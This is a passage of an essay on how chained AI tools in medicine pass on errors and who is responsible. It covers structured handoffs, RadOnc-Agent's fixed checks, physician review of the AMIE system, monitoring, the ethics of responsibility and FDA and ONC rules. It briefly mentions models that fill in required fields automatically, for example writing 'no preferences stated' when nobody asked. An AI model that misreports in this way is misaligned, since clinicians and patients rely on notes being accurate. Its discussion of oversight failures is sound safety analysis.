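Doctors hand patients over to one another at every change of shift, and hospitals have tested ways to improve these handoffs. The best-known is I-PASS, named after the five parts of a handoff: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last part, the incoming doctor repeats the main points so that the outgoing doctor can correct any mistakes.

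Amy Starmer of Boston Children's Hospital and her collaborators introduced the I-PASS handoff programme at nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada between 2011 and 2013, and studied 10,740 admissions (MDedge's *Inpatient handoff program reduced errors*). Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries from 4.7 to 3.3, according to The Hospitalist's *Does the implementation of a handoff program lead to improved patient safety?* Handoffs took no longer than before.

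The study compared each hospital with itself at an earlier time, so other changes could explain part of the improvement. The programme also combined the form with training, observation by senior doctors and a campaign to keep the habit going, according to *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014). Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that eight of nine elements of the handoff were still better after 18 months, but readmissions did not change significantly. Doctors also tend to drift away from the format, but software can help. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic tool raised compliance from 73% to 96%.

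A chain of models could use the same structure, with required fields for the source of each fact, any remaining doubt and the patient's wishes. An ordinary draft of Mrs Pardo's note might read: "74-year-old woman on an anticoagulant, breathless on the stairs for three days. Denies black stools or red blood. Would prefer to go home." The table shows a fuller version.

| Field | Entry | Failure it guards against |
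|---|---|---|
| Severity | Possible emergency until the haemoglobin result arrives | Later readers trusting a low triage rating |
| Summary and sources | Breathless for three days (patient, through interpreter); takes an anticoagulant (medication list) | A scribe's guess that looks like a reported fact |
| Black stools | Unclear: the clinician asked, but the interpreter's question on the recording covered only red blood | A false denial |
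| Causes and doubt | Bleeding, or a clot in the lung; treating a clot could worsen a bleed | Only the word "clot" reaching the recommendation tool |
| Wish and reason | Wants to avoid admission because her husband can't manage alone; would stay if someone were with him | A wish that has no effect on the plan |
| Actions | Haemoglobin today: clinician. Company for her husband tonight: social worker | A task that belongs to nobody |
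| If she gets worse | Faintness or vomiting blood: call an ambulance | Going home without knowing when to return |
| Read-back | Interpreter read the summary to her in Spanish; she said her stools had been black for three days | An omission that no reader of the note could detect |

The read-back in the last row helps most because it gives Mrs Pardo a new chance to supply information the chain has lost, whereas every other field draws on information the chain already has. The source field also helps, because anyone who doubts a denial can listen to that moment in the recording, although they would need to understand Spanish.

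The form has drawbacks. The read-back takes a few minutes of the interpreter's time, and a longer note is harder to skim. Models may also fill in required fields automatically. A scribe that has heard nothing about a patient's wishes might write "no preferences stated" when nobody asked, so the field should distinguish "none" from "not asked". I-PASS worked between trained doctors, and its results do not show that models would use such fields well.

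### A shared record and fixed checks

Even a good note describes a single moment, but some treatments take months. Radiotherapy begins with a decision to treat and continues through scans, outlining of organs, dose planning, repeated sessions and follow-up, often with different software at each stage. *RadOnc-Agent* (Jiang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) connects 26 functions from this pathway at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona. A language model, GPT-5.2, reads a clinician's request and routes it to one of the functions. Each course of a patient's treatment has a shared record that stores earlier results. Before any function runs, ordinary code checks that all required inputs are present and that the patient, course and plan identifiers match.

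The researchers removed or replaced each feature in turn.

| Feature and measure | With the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model routing: right function chosen | 98.8% | 95.5%, with a router that matched requests to descriptions |
| Shared record: workflows completed | 96.5% | 84.0% |
| Fixed checks: calls with a wrong identifier that went through | 0% | 95.3% |

Routing by language model helped most with requests that resembled a neighbouring function, where its advantage was 7.3 percentage points.

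The shared record mattered more. The models and functions were the same with and without it, so testing single functions could not have revealed the difference. Jiang and colleagues conclude that single-function performance did not by itself predict how whole workflows would do. With the record, though, multiplying the success rates of single calls gives a close estimate. The longest workflows needed about seven calls, and 0.988⁷ is about 0.92, while the observed completion rate was 92.7%.

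For the third row, the researchers planted wrong identifiers in 360 calls. Without the fixed checks, the system detected only 19 of them. Ordinary code can easily compare two identifiers, and this result suggests hospitals shouldn't leave that task to a language model. The checks also stopped all 44 calls the model attempted without a required input.

These figures measure only coordination, because a workflow counted as complete if every required function returned a readable result, even a medically wrong one. Of the 600 scripted runs, 240 used canned responses. On the records of 60 real patients, the system completed 96.7% of workflows, but each workflow required only two functions, and the results did not affect anyone's treatment.

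A shared record can also spread mistakes. In the REPA experiments described earlier, an error in material all the agents read did several times as much damage as an error given to one agent. Each entry therefore needs a source and a way to correct it. The record also needs to cover what the decision depends on. Jiang and colleagues tested whether the system kept track of the patient, the aim of treatment, the prescription and the current stage. In Mrs Pardo's case, the record would also need an entry for her husband.

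### Separating the interview from the decision

A clinic can also let a model collect information but not act on it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, guardrailed AMIE, which was built at Google from an earlier medical chatbot, AMIE. One agent interviews the patient by text. A second agent checks every reply and rewrites any that contains individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or recommendation for that patient. At the end, the system summarises what it has understood and asks the patient to correct it, much like the read-back in I-PASS.

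A third agent then writes a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient. The physician can do this hours later, so nobody has to watch the interview.

The researchers tested the arrangement on 60 invented cases. Actors played each case three times, once with guardrailed AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice. Experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and other physicians rated the results.

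| | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The comparison gives the software an advantage. Google Research's *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* acknowledges that the workflow suited AI systems and that clinicians had no training in it. An automatic rater also scored the diagnoses in the second row.

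The physicians' reviews are more worrying. The physicians approved 93.3% of guardrailed AMIE's messages, but the raters judged only half of their decisions appropriate, mostly because the physicians had not edited the notes properly. Their edits improved the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. But they often added advice to seek more urgent care, which the notes sometimes lacked. One note reproduced in the paper did not mention that the patient might need hospital treatment, and Mrs Pardo might need a physician to correct the same omission.

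In an earlier study, a review took about 60% as long as a full consultation by text, so a physician could review five cases in the time of three consultations. But the patient has to wait for the review. A clinic would need an exception to the rule against advice, so that someone with signs of heavy bleeding is told at once to call an ambulance.

**AMIE with real patients.** *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of AMIE at a Boston primary care clinic. One hundred patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, while a physician watched every conversation live. No physician had to stop a conversation, but physicians stepped in three times to clarify or correct something. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included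 the eventual diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. Its management plans, which neither patients nor clinicians saw, were about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians' but less practical and less cost-effective.

In 16 of 60 surveys, the clinician had not had a chance to read the transcript or the summary before the appointment. A careful handoff doesn't help if the next person has no time to read it. The study had no comparison group, and it accepted only patients whose main language was English and who could use a computer, so Mrs Pardo could not have taken part. *The Lancet* has since published a study of AMIE in a primary care clinic, which Schaekermann (2026) announced in October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

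A randomised trial would be more informative. In February, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced one with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. In August, Google said the trial was still under way.

### Why not one model that sees everything?

All these remedies leave the decision split among several components. A clinic could instead give one capable model the recording, the test results, the medication list and the guidelines, and ask it to do the whole job. Nothing would go missing between the scribe and the diagnostic model, and it would be easier to assign credit for a good or bad result. The Stanford experiment supports using a single model, since Gemini working alone beat the best-of-breed chain.

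In the Optimas experiments, by contrast, a single model scored below even the untuned chain on all five tasks. But the gap on the research questions was only about three points, and the single model scored zero on the biomedical search task, presumably because it had no search tools. A fair comparison would give both the same tools.

A model that sees the whole decision also needs permission to read all the data behind it. At the Mayo Clinic, some of RadOnc-Agent's imaging functions remained confined to research because the hospital had not enabled the necessary access. Jiang and colleagues add that a radiotherapy patient's data sit in several systems, often with different identifiers and formats, so one model would need much the same integration work as a chain. Wide access also increases the harm a security breach could do. For example, a single model would need information about Mrs Pardo's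 marriage for some of its tasks, even though a separate coding tool would not.

Workload is a weaker objection. In the Mount Sinai study, a single agent's accuracy collapsed when it received 80 jobs at once, but a hospital could start a fresh copy of the model for each patient. But speed can limit a single agent in conversation. *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) reports that one agent can't currently reason carefully, watch a video and reply without awkward pauses. The video version of AMIE therefore uses one agent to talk, one to reason and one to watch. Physicians rated it on par with primary care doctors in simulated consultations. This division need not cause the failures described earlier, because all three agents work on the same consultation.

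Separate steps make an audit easier. If RadOnc-Agent produces a bad plan, an investigator can check which function produced each result and for which patient. A single model might leave a record of only its input and final answer, and its explanation of how it reached that answer could be wrong. A hospital could reduce this problem by requiring the model to record its findings at fixed points and to use logged tools for calculations.

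People also worry that one model would be a single point of failure. This worry is more justified for undetected mistakes than for outages, because a single model's blind spot would affect the note, the diagnosis and the plan at once. A chain protects against such mistakes only if a later component can detect them, which it can't do if it relies on the same defective note. For outages, a chain is no better than a single model and often worse. If five tools in a row each work 99% of the time and fail independently, the whole chain works about 95% of the time.

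Much of the single model's advantage comes from seeing the whole case, and a hospital can let several components see it too. A sensible design might use one strong model to read the case and reason about it, ordinary code to check identities and doses, and a clinician who can question the patient directly. This would not guarantee that the model served Mrs Pardo, because if its instructions favoured short hospital stays, it could follow them consistently throughout her case.

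### Following patients instead of tools

Whichever design a hospital chooses, it has to find out what happens to its patients. It could take a random sample of everyone who contacts the clinic, including callers who never get an appointment, and follow them for some weeks. Mrs Pardo's entry would include when she rang, which version of each tool handled her case, whether the clinician read the output, when someone found the cause of her symptoms, and whether she came to harm. Someone would also ring her and ask, in Spanish, what she had wanted and what had happened to her husband.

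The Boston study did part of this on a small scale. Three doctors read each patient's record eight weeks after the appointment to establish the final diagnosis, and the researchers checked that the two patients who missed their appointments were unharmed. But the diagnosis in the record is partly a product of the chain, because the clinicians who wrote it had received AMIE's list. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis. Some of the agreement between AMIE and the record may therefore reflect AMIE's influence. Monitoring should include results that depend less on a clinician's opinion, such as emergency admissions, transfusions and deaths.

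Counts of such events can reveal a large deterioration but not a small one. Suppose that 1,000 patients a month pass through a chain and 10 of them normally suffer serious harm. If the hospital investigates whenever the monthly count reaches 18, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once in six years. If the rate of harm doubled, the count would reach 18 in 70% of months, but if it rose by a fifth, the count would do so in only 6%. To find smaller changes, the hospital would have to pool data with other hospitals and read individual cases from start to finish.

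Those readers should begin with what the patient came for. In the Boston study, two of the 114 people who started a conversation with AMIE wanted help with something other than the recorded reason for their visit. A hospital that judged such visits by the recorded reason could count them as successes even if nobody had dealt with the patient's actual concern.

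## Who is responsible when nobody made the whole decision?

Suppose the clinician asks Mrs Pardo about black stools and red blood, but the interpreter leaves out the black stools, as in the interpreter study. The scribe's note wrongly records that she denied both. The diagnostic model ranks a clot in the lung slightly above a bleed, but the hospital has set the software to pass on only the leading diagnosis. The recommendation tool therefore receives only "clot" and proposes a higher dose of anticoagulant, which the clinician approves. Two nights later Mrs Pardo collapses from blood loss. She survives and wants to know who was responsible.

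This is the *problem of many hands*. Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) describes it in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility, and proposed asking whether each person helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

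The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the argument to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, describes how the problem arises at several levels. Within a software company, no one person makes all the decisions, because separate teams write separate modules. The finished program also depends on other programs and on hardware that can fail. Machine learning adds another level, because a company may build its product on a model that many people at another company trained. It also gives vendors a new excuse, because a vendor that advertises 94% accuracy can describe any mistake as one of the expected 6%, although that figure does not show whether anyone could have prevented it.

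### What Mrs Pardo might be asking

Her question could mean at least four things:

- *Causal responsibility*: whose acts or omissions contributed to the missed bleed?
- *Blame*: who was at fault?
- *Answerability*: who owes her an explanation?
- *Forward-looking responsibility*: who must now protect the next patient?

Someone who causes a harm without being to blame for it may still have to answer for it. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, discusses a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own but should still apologise and explain what happened. Giubilini uses the philosopher Maximilian Kiener's account, in which people are answerable for a harm if they helped to cause it and had an obligation to prevent it. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody would expect to be there had no such obligation, and so doesn't owe an explanation.

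The table shows what the main participants in Mrs Pardo's case knew and could have done.

| Participant | Knew, or could have known | Could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | That the question had two parts | Asked both, or told the clinician that one was missing |
| Scribe vendor | That scribes can turn an interpreter's omission into a false denial | Made the software flag answers given through an interpreter |
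| Model developer | That the model often ranks two causes close together | Warned buyers not to pass on the top diagnosis alone |
| Hospital buyer | Which tools feed which; how many patients need interpreters | Tested the chain on interpreted visits; changed the setting |
| Signing clinician | Her symptoms, her medicines, her slightly low haemoglobin | Asked about her stools again; delayed the drug |

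The interpreter and the clinician both helped to cause the missed bleed, since a full question or a refusal to approve the drug would have prevented the harm. But suppose either the false denial or the bare word "clot" would have been enough for the clinician to approve the drug. Removing only the denial or changing only the setting would then have made no difference, so the scribe vendor and the hospital could each offer the truthful excuse that correcting its own fault would not have saved Mrs Pardo.

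Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects a similar excuse, "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it clears one person it clears everyone. Thompson counts an act as a cause if, with no other sufficient cause present, the outcome would not have happened without it. If the model's doubt had reached the clinician, only the false denial would have stopped her from asking again, so the denial counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does the hospital's setting.

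Blame depends on what people knew and what choices they had. Negligent ignorance is no excuse, and Thompson points out that an executive need not have foreseen the exact mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were likely. The scribe vendor and the hospital could both have read the interpreter study, which found this same error. The hospital chose the setting and was best placed to see how the tools fitted together. On these facts it seems more at fault than the clinician, although none of its managers met Mrs Pardo. The clinician bears some blame too, because breathlessness and a low haemoglobin in a patient on an anticoagulant were reasons to ask about bleeding again.

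Even a fair division of blame may leave Mrs Pardo dissatisfied. Thompson concedes that the harm an organisation does can be greater than its members' faults combined. In this case, a shortened question and a badly chosen setting do look like small faults next to a nearly fatal bleed.

All five participants may owe some explanation, but not necessarily to Mrs Pardo. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a *forum*, meaning a person or body that can demand an explanation, judge it and perhaps impose a penalty. The clinician must answer to her patient, her employer and her profession. The model's developer may in practice answer only to the hospital that bought the model. Mrs Pardo can therefore question the clinician, who can tell her what the note said but not how the error got into it.

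The duty to prevent a repeat can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. Even if the developer could not have known how the hospital would use its ranking, it can warn other customers once it learns of the case. But the worst faults here were in the connections between the tools, which nobody was assigned to check.

### Is there a gap that nobody can fill?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. People are normally responsible for an outcome only if they could have known about it and had some control over it. If a machine changes its own rules while in use, its maker and its user may both fail to meet those conditions, and punishing the machine makes no sense.

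*Responsibility Gap(s) Due to the Introduction of AI in Healthcare* (Ferlito, Segers and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that shows the argument at its strongest. A radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI system, which experts accept as more accurate than human readers, classifies it as benign. The radiologist trusts the system's record and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour turns out to be malignant, and the patient dies. The radiologist had good reason to trust the system, and its developers may have been unable to predict this particular error.

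Daniel Tigard, another philosopher, replies that human judgement is opaque too. Doctors can't always explain how they reached a diagnosis, and unconscious biases may influence them, but they still have to account for their decisions. Relying on an opaque tool is also a human decision. Giubilini observes that this reply shows someone is answerable, but not that anyone is to blame. The radiologist owes the family an explanation, and the explanation may be good enough that nobody deserves blame. If that is a gap, medicine had it long before AI, because careful doctors have always made some unavoidable mistakes.

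Mrs Pardo's case gives Matthias's argument little support, because none of the tools used in her care rewrote its own rules, and someone could have checked for every fault that mattered. The case fits better with the argument in *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) that responsibility gaps appear when organisations mismanage situations in which several people could be responsible. Hospitals already handle many such situations. In Germany, for example, a head physician is legally responsible for a department, the hospital's management is responsible for staff and equipment, and a patient may also sue the attending physician. A hospital could likewise decide in advance who checks what each tool passes on.

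A hospital can assign duties only for failures someone has anticipated, and only to people it has authority over. It can't order a vendor's engineers to investigate an error. There may be no one assigned to handle a feedback loop between two companies' products.

Those involved could instead accept responsibility without waiting for anyone to prove fault. In *Responsibility gaps and black box healthcare AI* (2023), Nyholm, Lang and Blumenthal-Barby argue that responsibility gaps are real and cause serious moral problems, and that developers, clinicians and others should voluntarily take on some responsibility for outcomes that are not strictly their fault. This would help Mrs Pardo sooner than a long dispute about causes. The hospital and both software companies could apologise together, explain what happened and pay to repair the chain.

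Ferlito and colleagues reach a similar view through Ubuntu, a tradition in African philosophy which holds that a person is a person through other people. They would have everyone with a stake in medical AI, including governments and patients, share responsibility for the future.

Under a voluntary scheme, the company with the most to lose has the most reason to stay out. Sharing responsibility widely can also weaken it. Bleher and Braun mention the *bystander effect*, in which nobody in a group feels responsible enough to act, and Thompson warns that if everyone is responsible, probably no one will do anything. A joint promise would need to specify who does what by when, and that requires the organisational work that Bleher and Braun recommend.

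### Should the clinician answer for everything?

Making the clinician solely responsible avoids that vagueness. Mrs Pardo knows who her clinician is. The clinician examined her, owes her a professional duty of care and made the final decision. Knowing that nobody else will have to answer for that decision may also keep the clinician alert.

In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 Dutch heart specialists and 20 patients about a tool that uses routine health records to identify people who do not have coronary artery disease. Ten of the specialists and 11 of the patients thought the clinician should remain fully responsible for the decision. Four patients would divide responsibility between the clinician, who interprets the result, and the developer, who produces it. Three said the clinician should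 answer for the tool's errors but the patient was responsible for the final decision. One patient thought the developer should be fully responsible, and another thought the tool itself should be.

Some of the specialists were uneasy about accepting full responsibility for a system that they could not fully understand and that would sometimes be wrong. One made an exception for strict rules, saying that if a hospital required a particular action whenever the score was above 6, the cardiologist would no longer be responsible, because the choice would not have been theirs.

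The study appeared in October, but the interviews took place in 2020 and 2021, before scribes based on language models were common. The participants also discussed a single tool that was not yet in use. Someone who accepts responsibility for interpreting one score may feel differently about a note, a diagnosis and a recommendation that all depend on one another.

More recent studies found similar views. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), one patient said, "There has to be a physician behind it." The physicians agreed, but noted that they would be answering for tools whose design they did not control. One wanted developers to share responsibility but thought this unlikely. AI experts interviewed for *Bridging perspectives* (2026) also mostly assigned final responsibility to clinicians, though some added that it may shift back to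 developers who do not make clear when clinicians should use a tool.

Focus group participants in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were more divided. Some wanted developers, health systems and clinicians to share responsibility. One clinician argued that if a model breaks six months after installation and the hospital has not been monitoring it, the hospital is also accountable. Others worried that shared responsibility would leave patients unsure who was responsible for their care.

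These small interview studies suggest that patients want an identifiable person who will answer to them, although interviewees' opinions do not settle who is responsible. A hospital could meet this wish without pretending that the clinician controlled every step, and other people could still bear most of the blame.

### The human crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the person operating it can end up absorbing the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers. Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

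One of Elish's main examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish does not deny that the operators made things worse, but other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

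Mrs Pardo's clinician was in a similar position. Her display showed a false denial and a single diagnosis, and she acted on both. The hospital's investigation may correctly conclude that she "failed to verify the note", but that conclusion will not change the note, the setting or the next clinician's workload.

The clinician takes the blame for failures. According to an article on AIhub, people in this position also do the continual corrective work that prevents most failures, and others then credit the resulting reliability to the AI. If a doctor fixes a dangerous draft every day without telling anyone, the scribe looks safer than it is, and the hospital may see less reason to give her time for checking.

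*Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, reports two views on responsibility for AI. Some authors argue that physicians can be responsible only if they have had adequate training, while others argue that responsibility should depend on how much control a person has over the consequences. Control seems the better standard, because training can't reveal information that the software hides. A signature amounts to real control over a step only if the signer can see the evidence against it, has enough time and skill to judge that evidence, and is free to refuse.

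Clinicians can be formally free to reject an algorithm's output and still find it hard to do so. BMJ Future Health (2026) describes a clinician who doubts an algorithm's warning of thyroid cancer. Accepting the warning may lead to a needless biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification and reassuring the patient, and if the algorithm was right, the clinician may be liable for the delay. Accepting is easier and safer for the clinician, even when overriding would be better for the patient.

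By this standard, Mrs Pardo's clinician controlled the prescription. The clinician could have refused it, and the low haemoglobin gave her a reason to. She had much less control over the accuracy of the note because, unless she understood Spanish, she could not tell that the interpreter had shortened her question. She had no control over the hidden second diagnosis.

A hospital could measure how well clinician review works by planting known errors in simulated drafts, giving clinicians the time they normally have, and counting how many errors they catch. If they caught nine in ten wrong doses but only one in ten false denials, their signatures would be a good check on doses, but the hospital would need another safeguard for denials, such as reading the summary back to the patient. The test would also make it harder for the hospital to claim after an error that the clinician should have noticed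 it.

### An owner for the whole pathway

Disputes like Mrs Pardo's also occur in real hospitals. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026), a review of hospital AI, cites 12 missed diagnoses of lung clots where responsibility remained unclear.

Thompson proposes naming, before anything goes wrong, the people who must oversee an organisation's structure and correct its defects. If they neglect that duty, it is clear whom to blame, even when the harm has many causes. Thompson wants these overseers to hold new posts created for the purpose, and admits the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by adding more people.

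In Mrs Pardo's clinic, the overseer would be a named person responsible for the whole pathway, from the first phone call to the outcome weeks later. The overseer would keep a list of which tool feeds which, approve settings such as the one that hid the second diagnosis, and make sure someone tested the chain on visits with an interpreter. Mrs Pardo would also have one person to ring, who could find out what had happened and tell her in Spanish.

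The owner would need logs that link every output to its inputs. For this case, they would include the recording of the question in both languages, the draft and signed notes, the model's full ranking, the exact text the recommendation tool received, the version of each tool and what appeared on the clinician's screen. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through a chain of models as a solvable technical problem. But a hospital could use the logs to show that a clinician had a note open for only 20 seconds, and ignore the schedule that left her no more time. The owner should therefore examine workloads and settings along with individual actions.

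An investigation can also err by blaming only "the system". Thompson criticises the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to judge individual officials. One of its chairs later said that naming culprits would have destroyed the commission. Thompson argues that investigators need to identify personal errors to separate them from structural defects. Staff who fear punishment may hide mistakes, so hospitals have good reason to be gentle, but an investigation can record who did what without punishing anyone for an honest error.

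The owner also needs the power to stop the chain, or at least to switch off one tool. Without it, the owner could become another moral crumple zone, answerable for dangers that only someone else can remove. The clinic would need a way to carry on when a tool is off, such as typed notes and longer appointments. It would also help if the owner did not report to the department whose budget depends on the tools' savings.

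The strongest objection is that no one person can judge every part. The owner would need to understand interpreting, machine learning, bleeding disorders and billing, and could end up signing reports that only the people who wrote them understand, much as the clinician signs notes. A committee would know more, but each member could assume that another had checked the connections between the parts. Thompson notes that overseers learn most about an organisation by working inside it and making friends there, and that both can weaken their independence.

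Limiting what the owner must judge is part of the answer. Specialists can answer for the parts, while the owner answers for the connections between them and for making sure that somebody qualified has examined each part. An owner with no training in machine learning could still ask why the model forwarded only one diagnosis. This would not reveal every fault. Thompson supports the proposal with illustrative cases of large organisational failures, not with trials in clinics. A hospital group could test this arrangement by appointing owners at some sites and comparing how quickly sites with and without owners find and fix planted faults.

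The owner's power over outside vendors depends on its contracts. A large hospital can demand logs and explanations from a vendor, but a small clinic that buys a few licences may have to accept the vendor's terms.

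## Do regulators and courts judge the parts or the whole?

A clinic too small to bargain with its vendors cannot assume that a regulator has checked their tools. In the United States, no federal agency would have to check Mrs Pardo's chain as a whole, and some of its tools may not be reviewed at all. European law covers more of the connections between tools, but the most relevant duties do not apply yet. England requires the organisation that installs a tool to assess it in its local setting.

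The table gives the likely position of each component. In both systems, that position depends largely on what the maker intends the tool to do, so a new feature can change it.

| Component | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone triage tool | Device if it advises patients how urgently they need care; not if it only books appointments | Probably a medical device; emergency triage also counts as high-risk AI |
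| Interpreter | Not a product | Not a product |
| Ambient scribe | Probably not a device if it only drafts notes | Depends on whether it only transcribes or also interprets |
| Diagnostic model | Not a device if a clinician can check its reasoning and the decision is not urgent | Medical device that normally needs outside assessment |
| Recommendation tool | As for the diagnostic model; stricter if it issues a directive | Medical device that normally needs outside assessment |
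| Coding tool | Not a device | Usually not a device |
| Clinician | Needs a state licence | Needs a national licence |

### What US device law leaves out

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, lists administrative support, electronic patient records and some clinical decision support among them. The coding tool easily fits the first category. A scribe that only drafts notes could reasonably fit one of the first two, but one that also suggests diagnoses has to meet the test for decision support to stay outside the definition.

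That test has four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To escape device regulation, software must meet all of them:

1. it does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing
2. it works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines
3. it supports a health professional's decision without directing it
4. it lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software

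FDA's current guidance on clinical decision support software dates from 29 January 2026 and replaces a version issued three weeks earlier. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version had argued that it added conditions that were not in the statute. The current version is more lenient. A tool that offers only one recommendation still fails the third criterion, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria.

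One of FDA's examples, software that suggests diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, closely resembles the diagnostic model in Mrs Pardo's chain. The software in the example may name a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. In Mrs Pardo's case a bleed was almost as likely as a clot, so a model that reported only "clot" would not fit the example. But the hospital's setting removed the bleed from the output, and the four criteria concern the software's intended purpose, not each buyer's settings.

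FDA also holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check it. Faruq and Deoras connect this to automation bias, which they say increases when a situation requires urgent action. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attacks and strokes may therefore avoid enforcement, while one that predicts such an event within 24 hours remains a regulated device. A recommendation tool that estimates the chance of a serious bleed in the next two days is probably also a regulated device, though these examples don't establish exactly where the boundary lies.

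The fourth criterion protects the clinician less in a chain of tools than it would with a single tool. FDA recommends that software list the inputs it needs, state their required quality, and flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values. These requirements resemble the assumptions in a contract. But the false denial of black stools looks like a valid input. Mrs Pardo's clinician could check every step of the recommendation tool's reasoning and find it sound, because the error happened two handoffs earlier.

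FDA's policy on combinations, *Multiple Function Device Products*, explains when the agency will consider how functions it does not review affect one that it does. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, relays FDA's example of a phone app that looks for skin cancer. FDA does not review the phone's camera, but it may assess how the camera affects the app's result. By the same reasoning, FDA could assess how a scribe's omissions affect a diagnostic model.

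FDA would have reason to ask only if a company sold the two tools as one product. JD Supra describes the policy as covering functions built into the same software or hardware, and Mrs Pardo's clinic bought its tools separately. Even if they were combined, the question might not arise. If the diagnostic function met all four criteria, FDA would have no device function to review. FDA also does not intend to review a function it has chosen not to regulate just because that function is part of a larger product.

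### The label that US hospitals are about to lose

A second set of federal rules applies to health record software. Developers can have their products certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to show users 31 facts about it, according to the blog essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). These include the tool's developer and funder, intended patients, training data, known risks and test performance. In a letter on the proposal to abolish this "model card", the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label.

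ONC abolished the label anyway in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule known as HTI-5. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, apart from a few provisions that follow on 1 January (GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*), so the label remains a federal requirement for a little over three weeks. Developers will also no longer have to manage the risks of these tools, or keep reviewing that work, as a condition of certification, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026).

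ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms belongs under FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic accepts the first reason but replies that the label's main readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor tools. The third reason is weak for a chain like Mrs Pardo's, since FDA leaves many decision-support tools unreviewed. A hospital with enough bargaining power can still demand the label's information in its purchase contract.

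The label would have helped Mrs Pardo only indirectly. A buyer who read that a diagnostic model was trained on typed notes might have asked how it handled a scribe's notes from interpreted visits. But the label described one predictive tool at a time. It did not cover a scribe that only drafted text, and it had no entry for the tools that supply the model's input or use its output. US hospitals never had a federal label for the whole pipeline, and the repeal makes the pipeline harder to assess by removing information about its parts.

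### Who must look at the connections in Europe?

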